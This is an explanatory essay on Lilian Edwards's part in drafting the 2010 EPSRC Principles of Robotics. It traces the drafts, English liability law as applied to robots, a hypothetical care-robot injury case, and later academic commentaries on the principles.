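# Lilian Edwards and the EPSRC Principles of Robotics

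## The 2010 retreat and Edwards's first draft of the rules

The Principles of Robotics are five short rules for people who design, sell and use robots. A group of academics, engineers and others wrote them in September 2010 at a retreat in the south of England. Two public funders of British research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), held the retreat. Lilian Edwards, a lawyer in the group, drafted the first three rules. EPSRC put the rules online in 2011, and the journal *Connection Science* printed them in 2017. They have never had the force of law, and the group did not intend them to.

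Edwards is a scholar of internet law, which covers online privacy, online trade and the liability of internet companies. According to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile*, she has worked on law and artificial intelligence since 1985. In the autumn of 2010 she was moving from a chair in internet law at Sheffield to a new one at Strathclyde. She also blogged as Pangloss, and two of her posts are the main evidence for her part in the Principles.

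### Why the research councils held the retreat

The retreat followed from a discussion at EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel, which dealt with public concerns about research, as Alan Winfield (2010) reported from the hotel in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* In November 2009 the panel had taken an extra agenda item on intelligent robots, introduced by Winfield and another robotics researcher, Noel Sharkey. Winfield (2009), in *Robot ethics at the EPSRC societal issues panel*, described the theme of his talk as "the ethical roboticist", meaning the researcher's duties rather than the machine's conduct. Early in 2010 he returned to the theme. Winfield (2010), in *The Ethical Roboticist*, argued that people in his field could no longer work in "a moral vacuum", and pointed out that most of their projects went through no ethical review unless they involved clinical trials or human subjects.

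The funders were also afraid of a public backlash. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, was at the retreat. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls the worry that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The participants heard that this would severely threaten the economy. By her account, the government was also thinking of particular people who had been spreading fear of robots in the media, and wanted to turn attention towards safety. RCUK's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Timeline* (2013), the councils' own public description, gives a blander purpose, to "encourage and challenge researchers to think more broadly" about the ethical and social effects of their work. Both accounts can be true, and Edwards's blog supports Bryson's. Writing in the week of the retreat, Edwards hoped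 to avoid the "moral panics and backlashes" that had met GM crops, the MMR vaccine and stem cell surgery.

Winfield counted about 25 people at the retreat, which was held in a hotel in the New Forest. The core group was roboticists and AI researchers, joined by academics from law, psychology, philosophy, art history and performance. Edwards also lists people from industry and journalism. She reported that millions of robots already existed, but that the sophisticated ones had mostly worked in industrial zones, apart from people. Now they were moving into homes and hospitals, among children and the elderly, and some could lead a confused patient to believe they were alive. She also wrote that the armed forces were paying for much of the most advanced work.

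Bryson recalls that the group had little guidance and "no deliverable required", but the academics wanted something to show for their time, and everyone spent a good part of the final day on the rules. By her account, the Principles were improvised by people who had come to talk. She was writing more than five years later, though she added that the other authors she had checked with agreed with her reconstruction.

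### Laws for roboticists

The talk had turned, as it usually does, to Isaac Asimov. In his 1942 story *Runaround* the science fiction writer gave his robots three laws:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two.

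Winfield had always insisted that Asimov's laws of robotics had "no value whatsoever" outside fiction. He changed his mind at the retreat because the laws turned out to be a good starting point for a rewrite.

The group explained why it set Asimov's laws aside in the introduction to the published rules, which *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted from the 2011 web version. Asimov wrote the laws as a plot device, and his stories showed how to get round them. The laws would also fail in practice, because no robot could know every way in which a person might come to harm, and none could obey every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. The group's main objection was that the laws treat robots "as if they were people", when the humans who design and use them "must be the actual subjects of any law".

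Edwards reached the same conclusion by a slightly different argument. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, a post of 1 October, Edwards (2010) argued that robots could not understand commands in ordinary language, reason with them or be forced to obey them, and she did not expect that to change in the foreseeable future. The people who design, buy, operate and modify robots do understand language, law and social ethics, so she held that they, rather than the robots, are the subjects of the law and the responsible agents. "So it is laws for roboticists we need", she concluded, and thanked Winfield "for that last bit". That credit is consistent with the dates, since he had been talking about ethical roboticists for almost a year. Similar ideas had also appeared outside Britain. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) reported that two engineers, one of them David Woods,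 had proposed alternatives to Asimov's laws that started from responsible humans.

Edwards's first premise is less convincing now than it was in 2010. *AI and the Law* (2025), from the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes software that takes a request to book a holiday, breaks it into steps and carries them out. Machines now routinely follow instructions in plain English. This would undermine the case for "laws for roboticists" if the case depended only on whether robots can understand rules, but the group's printed version is based on who must answer for harm. Even a robot that understood a rule perfectly would have no money to compensate anyone. Winfield qualified his own version when he wrote from the retreat that there could be no laws for robots because robots are not persons, "or at least not for the foreseeable future".

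### From three rules to five

Edwards says she scribbled her three laws "on the back of an envelope". The group then worked on them, particularly a small subgroup that included Edwards, Winfield and Bryson, which added two rules on transparency and attribution. Her wording could also mean that Bryson alone added the two rules, but Edwards wrote of "the two we added" in a reply to a reader under the post, so it is more likely that the whole subgroup added them. She posted only her own three laws, called them preliminary, and asked that nobody blame EPSRC or the other participants for the laws' faults.

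| | Edwards's draft, October 2010 | The Principles as published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots are "multi-use tools". Do not design them solely or mainly "to kill", except for national security. | The same, but the ban is on designing them "to kill or harm humans". The exception stays. |
| 2 | "Humans are responsible for the actions of robots." Design and operate robots, as far as practicable, to comply with existing law and with fundamental rights, including privacy. | "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The duty to comply stays. |
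| 3 | Robots are products. Design them by processes that assure safety and security, which does not rule out "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity". | The same, without the words about integrity. |
| 4 | No equivalent. | Robots are "manufactured artefacts". Do not design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users; their machine nature should be transparent. |
| 5 | No equivalent. | Every robot should have an identifiable person with legal responsibility for it. |

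In the published first rule, the word "harm" extends the ban to robots built to injure as well as those built to kill, while "humans" limits it to robots meant for use against people. A reader had commented under Edwards's post that her wording, taken literally, would forbid automated abattoirs, as well as machines for execution and assisted suicide. The published wording allows automated abattoirs. Edwards did not answer the point there, and the group may have made the change for its own reasons. The exception for national security was already in her draft. It survived a good deal of argument, and Winfield (2011), in *Revisiting Asimov*, admitted to a critic that it was the part he was "least happy with".

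Edwards's draft of the second rule made people answerable for what robots do. The published version keeps this and adds that robots are not the kind of thing that can be responsible. Bryson recalls that the rule first meant only that robots are ordinary technology under ordinary law, and that it became a warning against mistaking an AI for a moral subject as the group shaped the five rules into a set. The new phrase resembles one in Edwards's post, which denies that robots are "responsible agents in ethics". This suggests that she may have supplied it, but the evidence is weak because philosophers often use the phrase and some were present.

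The third change is the only outright deletion. Bryson says that the first three rules were meant to correct Asimov's, and Edwards's clause about integrity looks like a remnant of Asimov's third law, under which a robot protects itself. In the commentary below Principle 3, Boden and colleagues write that the group "chose to delete a phrase" that had secured the right of makers or owners to build in "self-defence" capabilities. They do not quote the phrase, but it is almost certainly Edwards's clause. They give the example of a robot that gives thieves or vandals an electric shock, and say that no robot should ever be "armed" to protect itself. They add that this goes further than existing law, under which the only question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without reasonable excuse.

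Edwards's wording was milder than that description suggests. A "reasonable capacity" to safeguard integrity could cover a locked casing or an alarm as easily as a taser. The group took the permission out of the rule, but still accepted that owners may want to protect their robots, as they protect houses and cars, and left open how far they may go.

### Publication and authorship

Winfield made the five rules public in May 2011 in an article in *New Scientist*. The draft had already circulated among British roboticists in February and at a European robotics meeting in Sweden in April, and EPSRC was collecting the responses. None of them changed the text. Boden and colleagues state that the 2017 version is the 2011 one with minor editorial corrections. One of those corrections seems to have introduced an error, changing "designed & operated" to "designed; operated" in the rule that robots should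 be designed and operated lawfully.

Winfield called the wording a "negotiated compromise" when he announced it, and Bryson knew of no author who was entirely happy with it. On the day of Winfield's announcement, Edwards (2011), in *Return of the Robots! and Hay on Wye Festival!*, likewise described the five principles as the "committee" version of her laws. She also mentioned the group's commentary, "which I wrote a fair bit of", without saying which parts were hers. The passage on assault and reasonable excuse may be, since it reads as if a lawyer wrote it, but that is a guess, and Bryson remembers the group extending some of the documentation by consensus after the meeting. Fourteen people put their names to the principles and commentary, in alphabetical order. A sentence from the commentary is therefore good evidence of what the fourteen agreed to publish but, taken alone, weak evidence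 of what Edwards thought.

### Four legal terms

One reader of the October post asked why anyone needed these rules, arguing that existing law could surely cope if it held designers or owners responsible for what their robots did. Edwards largely agreed. She replied that the rules were a blueprint for designers and users, not advice for lawyers, and were meant "above all, to reassure the public". She thought the law already had adequate models for liability in negligence, product liability and the rules on animals, though the results "may need tweaking". The debate over responsibility for robots has used the terms negligence and product liability ever since, along with two others.

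**Negligence** is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The injured person must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists these requirements for cases that no contract settles.

**Product liability** makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product, usually without proof that anyone was careless. In the UK it rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission's *Product liability* explains that consumers are spared that proof because a manufacturer may know far more than they do about how the product works. Parliament wrote the Act with tangible goods in mind. A robot is a tangible good, but it is less certain whether the Act covers software by itself.

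Within a week of Edwards's post, the Society for Computers and Law published a friendly but doubtful response, *Robots and Law* (2010). It called the product approach "immensely tempting" but suggested that it would probably not be enough for machines that learn, a difficulty Edwards had already raised. The response also asked whether Britain might one day want a "Robot Commissioner" modelled on its data protection regulator.

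**Product safety law** sets rules that a product must meet before and while it is on sale, whether or not it ever hurts anyone. It is separate from the law on compensation, and Parliament can change either without the other. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 began a reform of product safety but left strict liability for defects unchanged.

**Legal personality**, or personhood, is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue and be sued. Humans and companies both have it, so the law can give it to things that are not alive. No AI system has it in English law. Edwards made the same point in 2010 when she wrote that robots are not "subjects of the law".

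## How the published principles assign responsibility

The group published each Principle in two versions, a "semi-legal" one and a plainer one for the public, with a commentary underneath. The rules are too short to settle who is responsible for what, so most of the legal argument is in the commentaries. In Principle 3, the group used the word "product" more narrowly than a lawyer might expect.

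### Robots as products

In their commentary on Principle 3, which calls robots products, Boden and colleagues write about household appliances and children's toys, which people can buy with confidence because of kite-marks (a British sign that a product has passed its tests), national and international standards, and methods for testing software. They wanted similar rules for robots "as soon as possible", including checks on how well a robot resists hackers. The public would then know that makers had taken every safeguard before a robot went on sale, and makers would know exactly what they had to do. The commentary does not mention defects or compensation, which the Consumer Protection Act covers.

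Principle 3 deals with product safety law and gives no guidance on who would pay if a robot passed every test and still broke someone's arm. The label "product" also changes little, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 would cover a physical robot whatever the group had called it.

A reader of Edwards's October 2010 post pointed out that nobody can build an operating system without errors, and asked whether robots would have to wait until somebody could, even though cars don't have to. Principle 3 avoids this problem because it requires good processes, not faultless machines, but the group was less careful in the commentary, where it described software testing as a way "to make sure the bugs are out". A bigger gap is that the safeguards in the commentary all come before sale, although a robot that learns keeps changing afterwards.

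### Duties for designers, makers, owners and users

Principle 2 makes humans the responsible agents and requires robots to be designed and operated lawfully. One of the group's two purposes was to remind designers, who are not lawyers, that a robot which does its job as well as possible can still conflict with people's rights. The commentary gives the example of a robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. This may be good medicine, but the person also has a right to privacy and to refuse treatment, so designers should think about off-switches and time limits on stored data.

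The other purpose was to make clear that robots are "just tools", and the group assigned responsibility to designers, manufacturers, owners and users. Designers sometimes have to think ahead, because robots may learn and adapt. Users also have responsibilities, because they can make a robot do things its designer never foresaw. An owner may have to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child to play with. The group did not rank these duties or explain what happens when they overlap.

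The group insisted that if a robot's actions "turn out to break the law", the responsibility will always belong, legally and morally, to "one or more human beings". Read literally, this excludes companies, which make most robots and are legal persons but not human beings, though the group is very unlikely to have meant to exempt them.

The sentence also covers less than it seems to. A robot is not a subject of the law, so its actions can break the law only in the sense that a person has broken it by means of the robot. The sentence therefore means only that a person is responsible when a person has broken the law, which is true but almost uninformative. It does not cover an accident in which everyone involved kept the law.

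### Finding out what a robot is and who answers for it

Under Principle 4, anyone who owns or meets a robot should be able to "lift the curtain", a phrase from *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is and perhaps what it was made to do. The group did not object to robots that seem intelligent or affectionate, and thought robot toys might comfort people who cannot keep a pet. But it worried that once someone had become attached to such a toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs or desires, and charge the owner or the family for meeting them. The group found this principle the hardest to word. It considered visible bar-codes, or a database in which a parent could look up a robot's functions, and left the choice open.

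Principle 5 is about who is responsible for a robot. The group compared two ways Britain treats things that can hurt people. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) records the "registered keeper" of every car, while the group wrote that nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or cat. The group preferred the car model because people would want to stop a robot that was doing harm and might also want compensation.

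Boden and colleagues sketched two ways to record who is responsible for each robot. The first was a licence and register, which might cover all robots or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as one that roams outside a house or works in a school or hospital. In the second, every robot would come with a searchable online licence naming the designer or manufacturer and "the responsible human who acquired it". That licence could also include the information about functions that Principle 4 calls for.

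Under either version, the person named would not automatically be liable. The rule refers to "the person with legal responsibility", in the singular, but the commentary allows people to share or transfer liability. A designer and a user might both be at fault if a robot malfunctioned because of both bad design and the user's modifications. The group thought legal rules for such cases already existed, though it said "we" might want to clarify them or require insurance. The register would give an injured person "a place to start".

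The comparison with cars slightly overstates what a register can do. In Britain, the money for victims comes from drivers' compulsory insurance or, if the driver is uninsured, from a fund that insurers pay for. The group mentioned insurance only in a parenthesis.

### Three separate claims

The commentary on Principle 5 begins with a quick run of statements. Robots are tools and never bear legal responsibility, so when one goes wrong and does damage, "a human will be to blame". The group then concedes that finding this human may not be easy, and brings in the register. Three claims are mixed together here:

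- Robots are not legal persons.
- Whenever a robot does harm, some human or company is liable.
- Existing law can find whoever is liable.

The claim about personhood is secure, at least in English law, but it only rules out the robot as a defendant. It doesn't establish that anyone else is liable. A ladder is clearly a tool, yet if a well-made and well-kept ladder gives way because of a flaw that nobody could have detected, there may well be nobody who owes the injured person compensation. The Law Commission accepts that AI systems have no legal personality, but in 2025 it warned of cases where "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm they do, as PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports.

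Roman law offers an older example. In *Res Robotica! Liability and Driverless Vehicles* (2014), an article for the Society for Computers and Law that cites Edwards and the Principles, Peter Lee and Sabrina Richards explain that slaves had no legal personality, so nobody could enforce a contract against one. This was awkward for masters who used slaves to run their businesses. The Romans' solution was the *peculium*, a pot of assets that the master owned and the slave used, which trading partners could claim against. The slave still had no legal personality, and the law had to decide separately who would pay and from which assets. Lee and Richards also describe the Italian scholar Ugo Pagallo's proposal for an insured "digital peculium", under which people hurt by a robot would claim against a fund instead of the robot's owner, manufacturer or designer, so compensation would not depend on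 finding a human to blame.

The group may have meant the claim about liability as a demand rather than a description. It wrote in the introduction that responsibility for robots "must always lie with human beings", which is reasonable as ethical advice to designers. But such a demand still needs a law to put it into effect, such as strict liability without exceptions or compulsory insurance.

Finding the person responsible under existing law involves getting a name and address and proving that the person named is liable. A register is a good way to get the name and address, but it does very little to prove liability.

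### The robot that learns

Edwards raised the hardest case in her October post, before the group published anything. She asked whether a manufacturer is liable in negligence if it could not "reasonably foresee" what its robots might do "after a few months in the wild", but she did not answer the question.

The reader who had doubts about testing made the same objection to her second rule. If someone uses a robot in a way that its maker could not have predicted, and that the user had no reason to think was wrong, it might be unreasonable to put the burden on any individual, or possibly even on a company. The reader concluded that either there is no moral agent or "we start to think of the robot as the ...".

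The first half of that is plausible, but the second half is unnecessary. Many accidents have no culprit, and people don't feel driven to blame an object involved, such as a ladder. Compensation doesn't require blame either, since under strict liability a person can have to pay without having done anything wrong.

Edwards replied in the comments that existing law already had adequate models, whose results "may need tweaking". This does not directly answer the objection. She addressed the reply to a commenter called phbradley, but it fits a different, anonymous comment just above it, which proposed making designers or owners vicariously liable for their robots, as employers are for their employees. She added that she wanted "to do some research into that next", so her reply is best read as a first opinion.

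The anonymous proposal would need new legislation. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's wrong, and a robot is not a person who can commit one. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker draws this point from a 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers.

The models she named, negligence, product liability and liability for animals, deal with unpredictability in different ways. Her question arises in negligence, and a defence in product liability raises part of it again. The law on animals may be the most promising. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is generally liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful and could not have predicted what it would do. But Parliament would have to extend such a rule to robots, and the rule would make the household that keeps the robot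 liable, rather than the company that designed it to learn.

Edwards was right that the law had models for assigning responsibility, but at least one of them now seems to need more than "tweaking". In 2025, the Law Commission called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

### An illustration: the care robot and the visitor

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a care robot to a woman, who puts it in her father's house to fetch things for him. Over five months the robot adapts to the household and starts to cross the hall faster in the afternoons, when the hall is usually empty. One afternoon a neighbour steps out of the kitchen, and the robot knocks her down and breaks her wrist. The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved, so she has to rely on negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act.

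In a negligence claim against the maker, the company could hardly deny that it owed visitors some care, since homes have visitors. The argument would be about foreseeability. The company would say it could not have predicted that this robot would speed up in this hall. The neighbour would say that the company sold a machine which changes its speed with experience, so it should have expected one to go too fast somewhere and set a limit. Much depends on how generally the court describes what the company had to foresee. The 2026 statement favours the neighbour. It would make developers or deployers liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*), and collisions are surely a foreseeable kind of accident for a machine that moves around a house.

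In a different case, the robot has spent months near the father as he feeds his cat, and it begins leaving bowls of water on the stairs, where the neighbour slips. The company has a much better answer to a claim over that fall.

To hold the maker liable under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the neighbour must prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court would consider how the maker marketed the robot, its instructions and warnings, what people might reasonably be expected to do with it, and when the maker supplied it. The maker could not exclude this liability with a notice in the box.

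Two defences might protect the company, which would have to prove them. One is that the defect did not exist when the company supplied the robot, because the robot was slow when it left the factory. The neighbour could reply that the real defect was the lack of any limit on how fast the robot could learn to move, which was there from the first day. The neighbour's argument seems better, but few cases about AI have reached the courts.

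The company's other defence is to show that, given scientific and technical knowledge at the time of supply, no producer of such robots could have been expected to discover the defect. This raises Edwards's question about foreseeability again, but the Act puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in negligence the neighbour has to prove that the company should have foreseen the danger. The defence would almost certainly fail for the speeding robot. It might succeed for the bowls of water, and if nobody else had been careless, the neighbour would get nothing. The Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to keep these defences, with updates for digital products.

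The daughter owns the robot, but she did not make it, put her brand on it or import it for business, so the Act does not apply to her. The neighbour would have to prove negligence. If she had seen the robot rushing about and ignored it, or had skipped a safety check that the instructions required, the claim might well succeed. That result would match the group's view that owners sometimes have to supervise. If the robot had sped up gradually while she was at work, she was probably not careless.

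Much the same applies to her father, the user. He might share the fault if he had covered a sensor with tape, or kept telling the robot to hurry when the manual warned against it. The group had this mixture of design problems and user modifications in mind. If the neighbour was careless herself, a court could reduce her damages on any of these claims.

A register would give the neighbour the names of the company and the daughter. She hardly needs it here, since she knows the family and can probably read the maker's name on the robot. The group thought registration might be unnecessary where ownership was obvious. A register would be much more useful to a stranger whom a robot had knocked down in the street. Even without one, the Act gives some help in tracing the maker. An injured person who cannot reasonably identify the producer or importer can ask the shop that sold the robot. If the shop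 fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a reasonable time, it becomes liable itself.

Names would not settle the disputes over how fast the robot was moving, when it began to speed up, whether its sensors detected her, or whether anyone had altered it. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) analyses a similar case, in which a robot used for teaching injures a child. Proving a defect or negligence in that case would require an expert to analyse the robot's design and functioning, for instance by checking whether the child appears in the list of objects the robot had detected. That method is meant for faults unrelated to continuous learning. The neighbour's expert would also need a record of how the robot's behaviour had changed over five months, and the group did not propose that anyone keep one.

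## The 2017 journal publication and the proposed amendments

Other researchers found several of the same gaps when they reviewed the Principles in 2016 and 2017. *Connection Science* published their commentaries as a special issue in two parts, 29(2) and 29(3). The first part contained the Principles themselves, under the names of all fourteen authors.

Along with the five rules, Boden and colleagues reprinted the seven "high-level messages" of 2011, which are mostly about earning public trust. One is a commitment to contact journalists who publish erroneous accounts. Another is about whether there are limits to what should be openly available. The group favoured open-source software but had wondered what "script kiddies" (amateurs who run other people's hacking tools) might do with robots.

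The rest of issue 29(2) contained Bryson's commentary and others on what robots are, how the law might use the Principles, and weapons. Issue 29(3) covered Principles 2 to 5 in more detail and included a paper by Edwards and another lawyer, Burkhard Schafer.

### The Sheffield workshop

Nearly all the commentaries came out of a workshop in Sheffield on 4 April 2016, at the annual convention of the UK's main society for AI research. Tony Prescott, a roboticist and psychologist at Sheffield, chaired it. Winfield and Bryson were on the organising committee, so two authors of the Principles helped to run the review of their own work. As Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, the special issue's editorial, explain, the organisers asked for comments under three headings:

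- Validity: are the Principles right about robots, their developers and the relationship between robots and people, or are they outdated or misleading?
- Sufficiency: do they cover all the important issues?
- Utility: can developers, users and lawmakers apply them, or are they too vague, or too weakened by exceptions such as the one for national security?

Fourteen submissions arrived and the organisers accepted them all. The journal later added a commentary by Noel Sharkey, who wrote it after the workshop.

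The participants also voted on fourteen "amendments, additions, or reflections". Prescott and Szollosy report that nine passed by majority vote, but their breakdown accounts for only seven, six with at least 67% in favour and one with 53%. Several of the others got between 33% and 47%. Two successful proposals may be missing from the breakdown, or "nine" may be a mistake, so seven is the safer figure. The editorial does not list the proposals but refers readers to Szollosy's *Rapporteur's report* (2017), the last article in 29(3). All four percentages are consistent with fifteen voters, so the 53% may have been eight votes to seven.

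The workshop agreed unanimously on one point, that the Principles "should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process". The Principles' authors included no amendments in their manuscript for the journal, dated five months later. Bryson had argued in her workshop paper that policy documents should be hard to change, and that only a policy with at least as much government and expert investment should replace the Principles. Her argument would be more convincing for a constitution than for rules that the group improvised on the last day of a retreat and described in its introduction as "a living document".

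### Safety and responsibility on a hospital ward

In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, the philosopher Paula Boddington (2017) argued that a rule requiring safe products was redundant because consumer law had long required them. Her main objection was that nobody can judge whether a robot is safe without knowing its task and setting, and in a complicated workplace even the staff may not fully understand what their tasks achieve.

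She imagines a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink, since dehydration is common on wards and can cause confusion. The robot never spills, scalds anyone or gives too much. But patients who drink more may wet the bed more often, and staff may respond by fitting catheters. Some patients then become incontinent, rarely recover, and need specialist accommodation before they can leave. Others fall on the way to the toilet. The robot would pass every test the group listed under Principle 3, yet these problems might get worse as it worked better.

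Boddington also argued that if robots cannot be responsible, as Principle 2 holds, then when a robot takes over some of a care assistant's work, the assistant's responsibilities must move to someone else or be lost. Managers who would once have treated a mistake as carelessness might instead treat it as difficulty operating the equipment. She doubted that anyone could realistically use Principle 5 to identify one responsible person in such a system. She wanted testing where the robots would work, and compliance with local rules and norms as well as the law.

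The group already had a partial answer, since its commentary allows designers and users to share liability. Boddington concedes that some of these effects may be beyond the scope of any principles of robotics. Her wider definition of safety, which includes social, moral and aesthetic values, would also be very hard to test for. But the example of the drinking robot doesn't depend on that definition, because a patient who falls is hurt in the ordinary sense. It shows that checks are needed in the hospital as well as before sale, and the Principles do not say who should carry out the hospital checks.

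### Whether robots are just tools

Prescott's own paper, *Robots are not just tools* (2017), raised a more basic challenge. He noted that the "multi-use tools" of Principle 1 become "just tools" in the commentary on Principle 2. He agreed that most robots of the time were little more than tools, but objected that the group had turned a fact about current robots into a claim about what robots must always be. A robot might also be, for instance, a companion with which a person has an emotional bond.

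He separated what robots are from how people see them, which gives four combinations:

| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as more than tools |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are just tools | The main risk is deceptive design. | People may value a robot as a friend, or believe it suffers, however plainly it is a machine. |
| Robots have significant psychological capacities | People may mistreat robots that can suffer, without realising it. | People must learn to live alongside a new kind of being. |

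Prescott thought the Principles dealt only with the top left. For the top right, he cited a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel, whose subjects watched an animation of simple moving geometric shapes and described them as living beings, mostly people, though nobody had disguised the shapes. This suggests that showing people a robot's machinery may not stop them from becoming attached to it. Prescott added that people can become attached without being deceived, just as audiences feel real emotion at a play while knowing that it is a play.

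For the bottom row, Prescott relied on others' arguments, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that engineers might unknowingly build robots that suffer. Prescott wanted ethicists to ask how anyone would know if this had happened, but he did not say that it had. He disclosed that he was a director of a company developing companion robots.

Some critics thought that a robot must deceive lonely people in order to comfort them. Bryson replied that this was a question for experiment, and that people already care about fictional characters. Others thought robots might become more than ordinary machines. She replied that an AI is an artefact by definition, and that if AI ever changed what it means to be a machine, Principle 4 would simply require makers to tell people about the change.

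The definition proves less than Bryson suggests, since something manufactured could still feel pain. She accepted that it might be possible to build suffering into a robot, but thought doing so would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car. So she and Prescott disagreed less about what robots could become than about whether the Principles should discuss it.

Her better defence concerns liability. She explained Principle 3 as an attempt to stop makers avoiding it "by claiming robots have a unique nature". A robot's manufacturer should be exactly as responsible for the robot working to specification as the manufacturer of a car or a power tool is for its product. She recalled that the academics at the retreat were strikingly unanimous that robots' charisma was dangerous, because it might let companies and governments present a robot as the responsible party.

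Prescott's objections don't refute this defence. A dog can suffer and return affection, and its keeper may still have to pay when it bites someone. The group could have dropped the word "just" without freeing any manufacturer from responsibility. But the defence doesn't rule out every excuse. A company can admit that its robot is an ordinary product and still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would learn. "Working to specification" is also a weak test for a robot whose specification requires it to adapt.

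### Legal obligations and ethical demands

The philosopher Vincent Müller agreed with the general direction of the Principles and wanted to revise them rather than start again. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, Müller (2017) complained that they use "should" both for things the law already requires and for things that would merely be good. He argued that a designer might therefore treat a legal obligation as optional, and that the authors had not said clearly where they were asking for more than the law did.

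Müller's clearest example is the phrase "as far as is practicable" in Principle 2, which was in Edwards's draft. People cannot normally tell a court that they obeyed the law as far as was practicable. Müller also pointed out that a robot nobody sells, such as one built for research, may not legally be a product. In Principle 5 he wanted to replace "person" with "legal person", since the manufacturer will usually be a company, and he doubted that only one person would be responsible at a time.

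His view on liability was close to Edwards's position in 2010. He thought existing law might well be sufficient, because robots were not the first products that could go wrong with no obvious individual to hold liable.

The group could answer that it had meant to remind designers of existing law, and that its passage on self-defence did say where it went beyond it. Bryson describes the overall goal as communicating that existing law should be adequate for robots too. Müller's revision would still have helped, because the Principles don't indicate that a designer may face a penalty for ignoring privacy law but may face none for making a robot look misleadingly alive.

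Other commentaries raised problems of scope. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, found that the rules overlapped and doubted they were sufficient for future research. A legal commentary, *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics*, criticised the lack of a clear but flexible definition of a robot. This matters most for Principle 5, because nobody could run a register without deciding what belongs on it. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, thought the drafters had begun without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human, though a manufacturer's duties hardly depend on that.

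### Schafer and Edwards on hidden sensors

Edwards also proposed a change. In *I spy, with my little sensor*, Schafer and Edwards (2017) wanted to extend Principle 4, which forbids designs that deceive vulnerable users about a robot's machine nature. They thought that misleading people about what a robot can sense was a more widespread problem that affected everyone near the robot. Schafer, of Edinburgh University, is the first author, and the paper does not separate their ideas.

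Their argument starts from the simple ways people protect their privacy, such as drawing curtains, growing hedges, whispering or stepping out of sight. These methods work because people know roughly what a human neighbour can see and hear. A Victorian family could protect its privacy from a butler in the same way, since it knew what he could observe and that he would knock before entering a bedroom. A robot may already be in the bedroom, and it may detect heat or smell, or see behind itself.

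A robot's appearance can make this worse even when it is obviously a machine. If it has what look like eyes, people tend to assume it sees forwards, in ordinary light. Schafer and Edwards admitted that this claim needed stronger evidence. Under their amendment, designers should either avoid putting forward-looking, mammal-like eyes on a robot that senses infrared all around it or indicate its true capacities in some other way. They did not distinguish deliberate deception from designs that mislead by accident.

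The amendment can conflict with safety. In the paper's main example, a self-driving robot uses sensors to detect people and slows down when it might hit someone. Vandals could cover the sensors with paint and cause an accident, so the designer hides the sensors. Bystanders who would rather not be filmed then cannot tell where the sensors are or take harmless steps to avoid them. Hiding the sensors serves Principle 3, on safety and security, but reduces the privacy that Principle 2 protects.

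Schafer and Edwards thought that a designer could not resolve this without knowing how other people would behave. They set out three assumptions a designer might make:

- The public will accept an ethical duty not to interfere with what the robot senses or learns.
- The public will respect a narrower legal duty not to interfere in ways that are foreseeably dangerous.
- The public will not reliably cooperate at all, since some people break the law.

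Open sensors are much riskier under the last assumption. Schafer and Edwards therefore proposed a "quid pro quo". Designers would display a robot's sensory capacities openly. The robot would collect only the data it needed to move safely, use the data for nothing else and then destroy it. In return, people would let the robot have the information it needed, and would not tamper with its sensors or feed it false information where this could foreseeably cause danger. Schafer and Edwards call such trickery "gaslighting" a robot.

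The exchange covers more than personal data. A care robot guiding a visually impaired owner round a gallery may have to copy images of the exhibits to avoid bumping into things, even if the gallery forbids photography. In a factory, a robot may learn to work safely beside people by watching how they move, although their employer values them for that skill. Schafer and Edwards argued that the workers should let the robot watch when safety requires it, but that the company should not use what the robot learns to replace them. Ideally, the workers would get some acknowledgement or reward if the robot became a commercial success. Schafer and Edwards borrowed this idea from medical research, where people who volunteer information may share in the benefits.

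These duties for the public go beyond the Principles, which address the people who design, sell and use robots. Schafer and Edwards said that robots still have no rights and that "nobody owes them a duty". They compared a robot to a neighbour's barn, which has no claim of its own if someone burns it down, although the neighbour has been wronged. They were less sure whether confusing a robot wrongs its absent owner. British law does not generally forbid lying to a stranger who asks for directions, but they thought misdirecting a lost child would be different, and asked whether a machine that is still learning might be more like the child.

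Edwards and Schafer recall in the paper that the drafters of the Principles discussed giving robots a capacity for self-defence but did not pursue it. Seven years after Edwards drafted the clause about integrity that the group deleted, she and Schafer instead asked the public to respect a robot's "physical integrity", which would protect the robot without giving it the means to defend itself. They do not connect the two passages, so the link is only an inference.

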